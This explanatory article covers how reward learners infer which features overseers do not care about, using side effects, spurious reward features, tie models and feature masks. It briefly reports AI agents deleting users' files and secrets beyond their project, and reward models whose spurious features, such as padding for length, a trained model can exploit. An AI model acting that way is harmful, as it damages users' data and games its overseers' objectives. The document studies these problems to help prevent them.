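# Teaching AI systems what their overseers do not care about

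## The problem: which features should an objective ignore?

An AI system's objective distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones by their features, which are measurable properties of a state of the world or of an answer, such as whether a vase is broken or how long a reply is. The system ignores any feature the objective leaves out. When the objective comes from people, the system may ignore a feature they care about, or it may pursue or protect a feature they don't care about. Sorting features correctly requires evidence of what people don't care about. A person can give this evidence, called an indifference signal, by saying that a feature is irrelevant, permitting a change, or expressing no preference between two options. The overseer is the person or group whose judgements teach or check the objective.

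Take a household robot that has to cross a room and turn off a switch. On the way it can dirty a carpet, move a box or break a vase. The pieces come from two research papers: Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, gave a simulated robot a switch to turn off, with a carpet it might dirty and boxes it might move, and Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, put a breakable vase in a robot's path. Suppose the designer scores each way of doing the job like this:

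score = 20 × (switch off) − 1 × (steps taken) + a × (carpet dirty) + b × (box moved) + c × (vase broken)

Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 if it is false, except the one for the number of steps. The numbers in front are weights. A designer thinking only about the switch leaves out the last three terms, which amounts to setting a, b and c to zero. If asked, the overseer would have said a = 0 (the carpet is due for a wash anyway), b = −5 (the box might hold something fragile) and c = −50.

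| Route | Steps | What changes | Score with a, b, c all zero | Score with the overseer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | vase broken | 14 | −36 |
| Across the carpet | 8 | carpet dirty | 12 | 12 |
| Pushing the box aside | 10 | box moved | 10 | 5 |
| The long way round | 14 | nothing | 6 | 6 |

If all three changes have a weight of zero, the robot goes through the vase. This saves two steps over the carpet route, but the robot would do the same for any gain, however small. Zero is the right weight for the carpet, and the overseer's favourite route runs across it. If a more cautious designer gives all three changes a weight of −50, the vase survives, but the robot takes the long way round and scores 6 when it could have scored 12. The carpet and the vase need different weights because of what the overseer minds, not because of anything in the room.

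### Rewards learned from comparisons

The formula above is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or answer a score, which the AI system tries to make high. Shah and colleagues use the same linear form, a weighted sum of features. This form is convenient because ignoring a feature means giving it a weight of zero.

Nobody can write out such a formula for a helpful reply to a worried patient, or even for a good backflip. Developers instead train a reward model, a neural network that learns from human or AI judgements to act as the reward function. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which developers add a small final layer to a language model to turn its internal state into a single number. They then train another language model to produce answers that receive high numbers.

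The judgements usually come as pairwise comparisons, in which an evaluator (an overseer rating outputs) looks at two options and picks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated agent moving. They typically answered in three to five seconds, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

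To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one option depend only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. A score difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, 3 gives 95% and 6 gives 99.8%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as likely as possible. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

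A comparison also combines the effects of several features. Suppose the evaluator prefers the carpet route to the long way round. The difference in score is 6 + a, since the carpet route saves six steps. If dirt does not affect the score (a = 0), the model gives this choice a probability of 99.8%; if dirt lowers the score by three points (a = −3), the probability is still 95%. Five such comparisons would probably all go the same way in either case, so they would provide little evidence of whether the evaluator cares about the carpet. Comparing two equally long routes that differ only in the carpet would be far more useful, provided the evaluator can call a tie when neither is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the same point about written answers, noting that a choice between two replies does not settle how much the rater valued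 caution and how much concision. It also warns against reading the Bradley-Terry model as a theory of human values. The model is a local approximation to a messier process, and using it does not require believing that people carry scores in their heads.

### Two opposite starting points

Hand-written reward functions initially give zero weight to nearly every feature of the environment. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that an objective about one aspect of a large environment "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest. This indifference leads to side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require. A designer who anticipates that a robot might break a vase can add a penalty for it, but there are too many possible side effects to penalize each one. The robot might also short out a socket or damage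 the walls. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the environment may already reflect what people want.

A similar problem arises with current AI agents that work on people's computers. A request to install a program doesn't mention the rest of the disk, just as a formula with five terms leaves out everything else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving users' files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. One agent corrupted a settings file during an installation and then deleted it, along with every server configuration and access token in it. These are reported cases, so they don't show how often agents fail. Not all of them illustrate a zero weight either, because the study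 also found that agents cannot reliably recognise what their own commands do to files, so an agent could delete a file unknowingly even if its objective penalised deletion.

Penalising all change is an obvious fix, but it also penalises harmless changes. Amodei and colleagues considered the crudest version, a penalty on any distance from the initial state, and noted that an agent with this penalty would also resist changes that came about naturally or through other people. Subtler penalties avoid this, but if they cover every change the agent makes, the robot still takes the long way round. If the robot starts out cautious and then learns that the overseer does not mind changes to the carpet, for instance by asking permission, it recovers the six steps without putting the vase at risk.

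Learned rewards have nearly the reverse problem, because a neural network isn't limited to a short list of terms and can use anything in its input that helps predict the evaluator's choices. Suppose that in the training clips the carpet lies right beside the vase, so a robot that crosses the carpet usually breaks the vase. Evaluators reject those clips because of the vase, but a network can fit their choices almost as well by penalising the dirty carpet, and some of the penalty may well end up there. In a room with a carpet and no vase, the robot would then take a longer route around the carpet, which benefits nobody.

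The dirty carpet is then a spurious feature, one that goes along with good or bad ratings in the training data without being a reason for them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) informally describes such features as "useful in the training data but unreliable in general". In its example, "pizza" and "amazing" may both go along with positive ratings in reviews that say "pizza was amazing". Replacing each word tests whether it is spurious. The review usually stays positive if "pizza" becomes "movie", but not if "amazing" becomes "greasy".

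A simulation is the easiest place to see how such a weight arises, because the true preference is known. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates preferences that depend only on the quality of an answer's content, while a hidden factor raises both quality and length. The reward model gets a noisy measurement of quality and an exact measurement of length. A standard regression then gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true weight is zero, because length is a second, indirect measure of quality. Anyone who optimises against the fitted reward can therefore gain about 0.53 points per unit of padding without improving the content.

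A network can learn the wrong reward rule even when the rewards it is trained on are measured without noise. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network on the true rewards of a tiny grid game in which an agent scores 1 for covering a goal block. The network matched those rewards closely, but tests on positions the researchers had made up showed that it had learned a different rule: 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere, 1 if none is. It gave nearly the full reward when the goal block was deleted from the image. Agents trained on this reward still played almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even after the researchers added a second goal, so a wrong rule can be harmless for quite a while. The researchers noted that it would stop being harmless in a game with an object that made all the goal blocks vanish.

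OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a commercial case. Several generations of the company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had not set out to reward this, but traced it largely to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The audit doesn't isolate the effect of the words themselves, since answers that contain them may also be more playful in other ways.

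For a learned reward, evidence of indifference shows the developers which influences on the score to remove, whereas for the cautious robot it showed which restrictions to lift. If the overseer says that length is irrelevant in itself, training can push the effect of length towards zero even though length predicts approval in the data.

### Indifference and its lookalikes

An overseer is indifferent to a feature if, having considered it, they have no preference about its value. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a runaway trolley that will spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. (The "utility indifference" methods that Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, analysed are a separate subject: they make the agent itself indifferent to an event such as being shut down.)

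Someone who is unable to decide can look indifferent from the outside. Flanigan and Si's other trolley will spare either a thousand strangers or the person's own mother, and the person may have no answer to give despite caring about both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) counts options as incomparable when neither seems at least as good as the other. A small improvement to one option often distinguishes this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between the sandwich and the bag will take whichever becomes slightly better, but someone who can't choose between their mother and a thousand strangers still can't choose when there are a thousand and one. People also decline to choose for less dramatic reasons. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) includes cases where both options are unappealing, or where both are so attractive that choosing is painful.

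Forced comparisons hide whether an evaluator is indifferent or torn. If the evaluator has to pick and does so more or less at random, the Bradley-Terry model gives both options equal scores in either case. That is fine for the sandwich and the bag. But suppose the robot can get through only by breaking an heirloom vase or crushing a child's school project in the box. A torn overseer's answers would give the two outcomes equal scores, and the robot would then pick whichever saved a single step, when it ought to stop and ask. Christiano and colleagues kept the cases apart by letting evaluators say either that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They recorded the first answer as half a vote for each clip and threw out the pairs that received the second.

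Inattention is a further case, in which the overseer did not notice the feature or take it into account, whether or not they would have cared about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee, who carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to a human. An apple is also on the table, and it really doesn't matter. To allow for lapses in attention, they change the Bradley-Terry formula so that each feature enters a choice as attention × weight × feature. If either the attention or the weight is zero, the feature has no effect on the choice, so no number of such choices can show whether the person didn't care about the feature or didn't attend to it.

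Merker and colleagues therefore give the robot two different beliefs. Its belief about the apple's weight in the objective is concentrated near zero, while its belief about the weight of the distance to the human is spread evenly over all values, so the robot asks about that distance. A learner that kept only one best guess per feature could easily assign zero to both and lose the distinction between a feature known to be irrelevant and one it hasn't learned about yet. The sorting can be wrong, since it relies partly on a language model's guess, from a description of the task, about which features are irrelevant.

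A learned objective is insensitive to a feature, or invariant to it as some researchers say, if its score does not change when the feature changes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires insensitivity to anything that does not causally influence the true reward, and gives length and stylistic bias as examples. Ideally, an objective is insensitive to exactly the features its overseer is indifferent to, but either can occur without the other. The hand-written reward is insensitive to a vase the overseer cares about, while the network that treated the carpet as the problem is sensitive to dirt the overseer does not mind.

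Unlike a state of mind, insensitivity can be tested directly. Michaud and colleagues trained reward models on two Atari games and then erased the score display from the screen. The output for Breakout did not change, but the output for Seaquest became much noisier because that network had been using the displayed score to predict the reward. Passing such a test does not show whether the agent will leave the feature alone, however. A robot whose reward is insensitive to the carpet has no reason to avoid it or seek it out, so it will walk across the carpet whenever that is the quickest way to the switch.

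## What a tie tells a reward learner

When an evaluator finds two options equally good, the rating form may let them record a tie or make them pick one. If it records ties, developers can drop them, count each as half a vote for each option, or fit a model in which a tie is a third possible outcome. This choice affects how large a difference in score the reward model learns, and whether it learns anything from ties.

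Dropping ties is common. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's family of language models, discarded pairs of similar responses before applying direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, and in effect scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it. The household robot's best evidence about the carpet is a tie between two eight-step routes, one across it and one beside it, and dropping ties would discard that evidence.

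Forcing a choice keeps the pair but gives it a winner. Chen and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence in a dataset and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a near-tie, labelling the marginally higher one as the winner. Adding the near-ties to DPO's training data made the resulting translations worse, but adding them to versions of DPO that could record them as ties did not. Experiments with summaries showed the same pattern.

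### Half a vote for each option

Christiano and colleagues' half votes are the simplest way to keep a tie as a tie. Write d for the score of A minus the score of B. If the evaluator picks A, the training loss (the number that training tries to make small) is −log σ(d), and if they pick B it is −log σ(−d). The half-label loss averages the two:

tie loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − ½, which is negative when A scores lower than B and positive when A scores higher, so the loss is smallest when the scores are equal. It is 0.69 there, 0.81 when the scores differ by 1 and 1.55 when they differ by 3. Training therefore pulls the scores together, whichever is higher.

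In some settings, how ties are handled makes little difference. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict how simulated puzzles will respond to actions, using preferences between pairs of predictions. It compared dropping ties with labeling them one half. Neither method did better on all three puzzles, and the differences were small and mostly within the margin of error. However, a simulated judge compared the predictions and declared a tie only when both were equally far from the truth, which is a stricter standard than people use.

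### A model with a third outcome

The Bradley-Terry model has no probability for a tie, even if evaluators would usually decline to pick between equal options. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended it by supposing that a judge notices a difference only when it passes some threshold. Their version has a tie parameter, θ (theta), which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = σ(d − log θ)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − log θ)

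P(tie) = (θ² − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

The three probabilities add up to 1. When θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two equal options tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 1/3 when θ = 2 and 2/3 when θ = 5.

If θ = 2 and A's true score is 1 higher than B's, A wins 57.6% of the time, the two tie 26.9% of the time, and B wins 15.5% of the time. If the tie button is removed and evaluators who would have pressed it choose at random, half of the ties go to A, which then wins 71.0% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 71.0% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.90, so the reward model learns a difference of 0.90 instead of 1.

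Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove the general result. If people follow the Rao-Kupper model and break their ties at random, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices learns

learned difference = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The added term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the difference towards zero. The shrinkage is at most log((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. With θ = 5, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.58. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the shrinkage, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

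The bias matters when training weighs the score against something else, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. It would not matter if the reward model only had to identify the better option, because that option still gets the higher score. The bias also shrinks small differences by a larger proportion than big ones, so minor preferences become weaker relative to major ones.

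Counting a tie as half a vote for each option has the same bias as flipping a coin, because both contribute the same loss when averaged over many comparisons. The model again learns a difference of 0.90. Dropping the ties makes the learned difference too large, since A wins 79% of the remaining choices, which corresponds to a difference of 1.31.

But whether dropping ties distorts the scores depends on how people decide to call a tie. Davidson's rival extension, published in 1970, keeps the ratio of wins to losses the same as in Bradley-Terry however many ties there are. If people behave that way, dropping ties doesn't distort the scores. In the table below, the true difference is 1, and equally good options tie a third of the time.

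| What happens to ties | Difference learned if people follow Rao-Kupper | Difference learned if people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Random forced choice, or half a vote each | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Dropped | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Modelled with the matching formula | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that people break ties at random. An evaluator with no preference may tend to pick the longer answer, or the first one. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and evaluators who would have called a tie pick the longer one 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model then scores the longer answer log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher, even though the evaluators didn't care about length.

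*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of answers in a widely used dataset that shows how such a label could teach a habit. Both answers are about the dancer Ninette de Valois and contain the same facts, and GPT-4 gave each a score of 8.5. The dataset still marks one as preferred, and that one ends with the line "Confidence: 95%". DPO will make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, even if the model being trained already scores them equally. The paper's tie loss, which uses the Rao-Kupper formula, has no effect when the model's scores are equal and pulls them together when they differ.

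The evidence that modelling ties improves the trained system is mixed. Guo and colleagues tested their method on pairs with a clear winner. On human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, it reached 78.5% accuracy when 17% of the training pairs were ties, against 76.3% for DPO. On UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4, ties lowered accuracy from 77.2% to 76.4% for their method and from 76.4% to 75.0% for DPO. Some loss is unsurprising, because the ties replaced clear pairs in a training set of fixed size.

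Liu and colleagues subtracted the predicted bias while training on a dataset without ties. This raised a very small model's accuracy from 53% to 60%, but they had no ties from human evaluators to check the theory against.

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos and could call a tie. A plain Bradley-Terry reward model gave many of the tied pairs sizeable score differences, as if one video had clearly won. The Rao-Kupper version, with θ set to 5, gave most tied pairs differences near zero and kept large differences for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses the same model and θ for faster video generation.

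*SoliReward* (2025) explains why arbitrary score differences between equally good videos could cause problems later. Training a reward model only on wins and losses doesn't limit how much its scores vary among good videos, so some may get very high scores by accident. A video generator trained to raise its score will then converge on whatever produces those high scores. Adding a loss on tied pairs reduces this variation, but labelling unequal videos as ties makes the reward model worse at telling good videos from bad ones.

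### What a tie leaves open

A tie is weak evidence that two options are equal. With θ = 2, an evaluator calls a tie 33% of the time when the true difference is 0 and 27% of the time when it is 1. Five ties in a row favour "equal" over "a difference of 1" by only about 3 to 1, and ten in a row by about 9 to 1.

Even if the scores are known to be equal, that says little about the individual features. In a linear reward the score difference is a sum:

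d = w₁ × (difference in feature 1) + w₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

A tie means this sum is close to zero. If the options differ in several features, the overseer may care about all of them and find that their effects cancel out.

Suppose the robot can push the box aside and reach the switch in 10 steps, or go round the box in 15. The overseer's weights were −1 for each step and −5 for moving the box. Both routes score 5, so the overseer calls a tie while caring about steps and boxes alike. A learner that doesn't know the weights can call them s and b and conclude only that

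10s + b = 15s, so b = 5s

The true weights satisfy this equation, but so do −2 and −10, and 0 and 0. If the learner starts with both weights at zero, they already satisfy the equation, so the tie won't change them and the robot will go on pushing boxes around. If the penalty for a step is already known to be one point, the same tie implies that the overseer considers moving the box exactly as bad as five extra steps.

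A second comparison with a different mix of features removes the ambiguity. If the robot can push the box in 10 steps or go round it in 11, an overseer who cared about neither feature would call another tie, which would give b = s. Both equations hold only if both weights are zero. The overseer in the example would instead choose to go round, by 9 points to 5, and the learner would find that both weights are negative.

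A set of ties shows that the overseer is indifferent to a feature if the learner can add, subtract and scale the feature differences between tied options until only that feature is left. Showing indifference to ten features takes at least ten ties, each with a different mix of differences. A thousand ties in which five steps always trade against one box are no better than one, except for averaging out mistakes. All this assumes that the reward is linear in the features. If dirt matters on the bedroom carpet but not in the hall, ties from the hall won't reveal that it matters in the bedroom.

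A reward learner can learn directly that its overseers don't care about a feature from a tie between two options that differ only in that feature, such as the two eight-step routes on and off the carpet. These pairs are easy to build in a simulated room but hard to find among written answers, because a longer reply usually says something extra. Developers therefore also write their own pairs and label them as ties, and the RewardBench 2 benchmark includes a test on ties.

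In *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators scored edited images from 1 to 4 on how well they followed the instruction, and separately on how good they looked. The researchers found that when two images tied overall, often one followed the instruction better and the other looked better, so their strengths cancelled out. They put each such pair into the training data twice, once with each image as the winner, and reported steadier training.

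Taken together, though, the two copies have the lowest loss when the model gives each image an even chance of winning, as with the half vote. The labels alone don't show which image was better at what. Keeping the two judgements separate preserves that information. For video, Liu, Liu and colleagues' annotators recorded a win or a tie separately for visual quality, motion and fit to the prompt. A tie on motion alone is much closer to a judgement about one feature, although motion itself has several aspects that could cancel out.

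### Where ties come from

Ties are too common to treat as a nuisance. In 2024, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4 had given both responses the same score in 17.0% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, and that people had declared a tie in 29.4% of the pairs in one set of Chatbot Arena conversations.

Identical scores may only mean that the scale is coarse. *IdeaReward* (2026) compared automated judges of research ideas and found that language models limited to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% of pairs. Reward models that produced decimals tied far less, and *IdeaReward*'s own models tied on about 1% or fewer. The number of ties also depends on the judge. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models whether the answers in each of more than 160,000 pairs were equally good, one found 847 ties and the other 3,553. A reward learner that treats all of these ties as indifference is partly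 learning the properties of the scale and the judge.

If ties come from small differences, as Rao and Kupper supposed, they should be most frequent between closely matched options. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found this pattern among pairs of models in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% across those in which neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The sample was small, with 34 pairs in total and only six in the closely matched group.

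*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion using about 160,000 pairwise votes, 30–40% of which were draws. Rating systems borrowed from chess treat a draw as a sign that two players are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues ran four such systems through the votes in order, predicting each result before updating the ratings, then repeated this without updating after draws. Predictions improved by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the improvement did not come from using less data.

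The draws depended on the question. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected the chance of a draw. This doesn't flatly contradict Lee, who measured how evenly votes split between each pair of models. Tang and colleagues used each model's overall rating, which is a cruder guide to how two particular models compare.

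These findings are less damaging for a reward learner than for a league table. If two models both give the correct capital of France, the tie is almost no evidence about which model is better, but the two answers should still get equal scores. The difficulty is in generalising from ties. If they come disproportionately from easy factual questions, they may show that a sentence of background makes no difference on those questions, but not whether it matters in medical advice. Some evaluators also call a tie because they missed a difference between the answers.

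### Indifferent or torn

A tie can also come from an evaluator who is torn between the options. Economists call this indecisiveness, and it is a problem for their usual way of learning preferences from choices. Danan explains in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that choices reveal preferences straightforwardly only if we assume people can compare every pair of options.

*Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) points out that both indifference and indecisiveness can produce random choices, so the random tie-breaking in Liu, Ge and Zhu's theorem is compatible with either.

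Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argued that an observer may still be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness by looking at choices. The standard theory assumes the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. Under this consistency rule, if two options are both acceptable when offered together, adding a third option cannot make only one of them unacceptable. Eliaz and Ok based their theory of choice on a weaker rule, which allows for people who cannot compare all their options.

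The robot that must either break an heirloom vase or crush a child's school project shows why the rule fails. Suppose the overseer won't choose between the two, and then a third route becomes available that also breaks the vase but is three steps shorter than the first vase route. An overseer who prefers less walking will reject the longer vase route, because the new one does the same damage in fewer steps. If they were indifferent between the vase and the project, they will reject the project route too, since it was only as good as the longer vase route. If they were torn, they may still find the project route acceptable, because saving three steps doesn't settle which object to sacrifice.

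A slight improvement to one option, such as the shorter vase route, breaks a tie caused by indifference but usually not one caused by indecisiveness. The improvement has to be large enough for the overseer to notice. With θ = 2, an indifferent overseer offered an improvement worth one point would still call a tie 27% of the time, so a second tie would be weak evidence of indecisiveness. With an improvement worth three points, they would pick the better option 91% of the time and call a tie only 7% of the time, so a second tie would be good evidence that the overseer is indecisive.

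A reward function that gives each option a single number cannot represent the torn overseer, because any improvement would break a tie between equal scores. The formal setup of *Indecision Modeling* makes explicit that "no preference" can be read as equal value only if answers are transitive, meaning that if A ties with B and B with C, then A ties with C. The torn overseer breaks this rule, because both vase routes tie with the project but not with each other. Rao and Kupper's threshold can break it too, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. A learner that finds this pattern should therefore try a larger improvement before concluding that the overseer is torn.

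People seem to behave this way when they are free not to choose. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) reports an experiment in which some subjects could put off a decision. Most of those who departed from the standard theory by deferring were better described by a model in which people choose when one option is clearly best and defer when some options can't be compared. A separate "can't decide" answer, like the one Christiano and colleagues offered, would identify many of these cases without further questions. Where the form has only a tie button, the learner can follow each tie with a second comparison in which one option has been improved. If three in ten comparisons end in ties, this adds 30% to the number of judgements.

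## Asking people which features matter

An overseer needs at least ten ties to show indifference to ten features, but one who can put their preferences into words might cover all ten in one sentence. Methods that learn from such sentences often turn them into a relevance mask, a list that marks whether each feature matters for the task.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot arm learning to pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every training comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the person prefers the large one. Suppose the reward gives some points for being the larger box and some for being red. The comparisons reveal only the sum of the two weights:

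| Size weight | Colour weight | Chance of preferring large red to small blue | Chance of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

All three rewards fit the training data equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind won't distinguish between them. In a simulated version with cubes, an ordinary reward model predicted 98.0% of new comparisons correctly when the larger cube was still red, but only 54.0% after the researchers swapped the colours. A model that worked from camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, which means it usually preferred the small red cube.

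The statement "colour doesn't matter" rules out every row of the table except the first. "I chose it because it's larger" rules out only the last row, because the reward in the middle row also favours larger boxes. To rule out the middle row too, the learner has to assume that the person would have mentioned colour if it mattered.

Demonstrations are ambiguous in the same way. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm along a curved path past a laptop and a human. The person may want the arm to avoid the laptop, stay close to the human or do both, but a reward for curved paths would also fit the demonstration.

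### What people leave unmentioned

In 2018 Basu, Singhal and Dragan proposed adding questions about individual features, called feature queries, to the comparisons that robots learn from. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to what people leave out of their answers. Its main test was a game about picking mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. The person picks the better of two mushrooms, then the one with the better colour, the better smell and so on for each feature. Finally, they describe in their own words which features mattered for the choice.

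The learner treats every feature missing from the description as irrelevant to that choice. It makes new training pairs by swapping the two mushrooms' values for the unmentioned features and keeping the same winner. Suppose mushroom A has poison level 0 and weight 1, B has poison level 10 and weight 2, and the person prefers A because it is less poisonous. In the new pair, a mushroom with poison level 0 and weight 2 beats one with poison level 10 and weight 1.

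In a linear reward, this pulls the unmentioned feature's weight towards zero. Let p be the part of the score difference that comes from poison and q the part that comes from weight. The difference is p + q in the original pair and p − q in the swapped one, so the training loss for the two together is

loss = −log σ(p + q) − log σ(p − q)

For any fixed p, the loss is smallest when q = 0. With p = 2, it is 0.25 at q = 0, 0.36 at q = ±1, and 1.32 at q = ±3. If the description leaves out several features, the learner swaps them in every combination, so a single answer that names one of six features can produce up to 31 new pairs.

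In simulations, this method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. Peng and colleagues also tested it on real people's descriptions of their flight preferences, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 turned each description into a mask over eight features, including price and airline. The method again outperformed training on choices alone.

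A study with 36 people playing the mushroom game gave similar results. The researchers gave participants reward functions to use in place of their own preferences and trained them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the participants knew exactly which features counted. The study therefore shows that people can report relevant features when they have a list of them, but it does not show whether people leave out things they care about.

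The evidence on effort is thin. The 12 people who answered questions about every feature reported more difficulty describing their preferences than the 12 who only compared mushrooms. Another 12 answered the same questions and also wrote descriptions, but they did not report significantly more difficulty than those who only compared mushrooms. With groups this small, the pattern may be due to chance.

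Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant assumes that people mention every feature that matters. They might do so if they know that the learner will treat their list as complete. Peng and colleagues chose not to ask which features were irrelevant, partly because they considered the question redundant, but the answers could add information if people also leave features out for other reasons.

An overseer may not mention a feature because it was the same in both options. If the overseer of the household robot prefers crossing the carpet to going the long way round "because it's shorter", they have no reason to mention the vase, which stays intact on both routes. Peng and colleagues' method handles this case because it only swaps values that appear in the pair, and swapping one intact vase for another changes nothing. They also considered a broader version that treats unmentioned features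 as irrelevant in general and gives them any possible value. That version would create pairs in which the shorter route breaks the vase and is still preferred.

The cautious version can still go wrong when one consideration outweighs another. Suppose the robot can push the box aside and arrive in 10 steps, or go round it in 20. The overseer's weights are −1 per step and −5 for moving the box, so pushing wins by 5 points, and the overseer explains that it is much shorter. After swapping which route moves the box, a 10-step route that leaves it alone is labelled better than a 20-step route that moves it. The overseer would agree with both labels, but together they pull the weight of the box from −5 towards zero. The pull from such a clear-cut pair is weak, but it adds up if the overseer keeps giving only the main reason.

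People may also leave out a feature because it seems too obvious to mention, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, or because they never noticed it. The learner then wrongly treats the feature as one the overseer doesn't care about.

A learner can make the assumption less strictly. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues use a language model to turn a stated reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the reward model represents what the robot did. The score then splits into a part that lies along this direction and a remainder:

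score = part explained by the reason + remainder

Training makes the explained part predict the person's choice. The strict version also penalises any difference between the two options' remainders, which assumes that no other difference between the options mattered. The loose version only requires the explained part to differ by more than the remainder.

The strict version worked better with the cubes, where size was always the true reason. On the picking task with swapped colours, it predicted 82.0% of comparisons correctly, against 63.3% for the loose version and 60.0% for a similar model without reasons. The loose version did better when the reasons varied and the irrelevant feature was the background colour. It reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, against 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version. The researchers attribute this to the strict version penalising legitimate differences that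 the stated reason doesn't cover.

Not every comparison needs a reason. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the strict version still scored 78.3% on the picking task. But these reasons came from a program that knew the true reward, so they were never mistaken or insincere.

### Turning an instruction into a mask

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues combine spoken or written instructions with demonstrations. Their method, Masked IRL, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of someone doing a task. It assumes that people choose good paths more often than bad ones, and that the probability of a path is proportional to e raised to its total reward. Training adjusts the reward model to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible.

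A robot's task is to hand over a mug of coffee near a table, a laptop and a human. Nineteen numbers describe each state: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the human and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. An instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" makes only some of these numbers relevant. GPT-4o receives the instruction and a description of the scene, and marks each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't.

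The simplest way to use such a mask is to replace every number marked 0 with zero before the reward model receives it. If the mask is wrong, though, the model loses information it needs. Masked IRL leaves the input intact and adds random noise to one masked number at a time, penalising any change in the reward:

masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σ over states s, Σ over features j, of (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with noise added to feature j) − r(s)|

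total loss = demonstration loss + λ × masking loss

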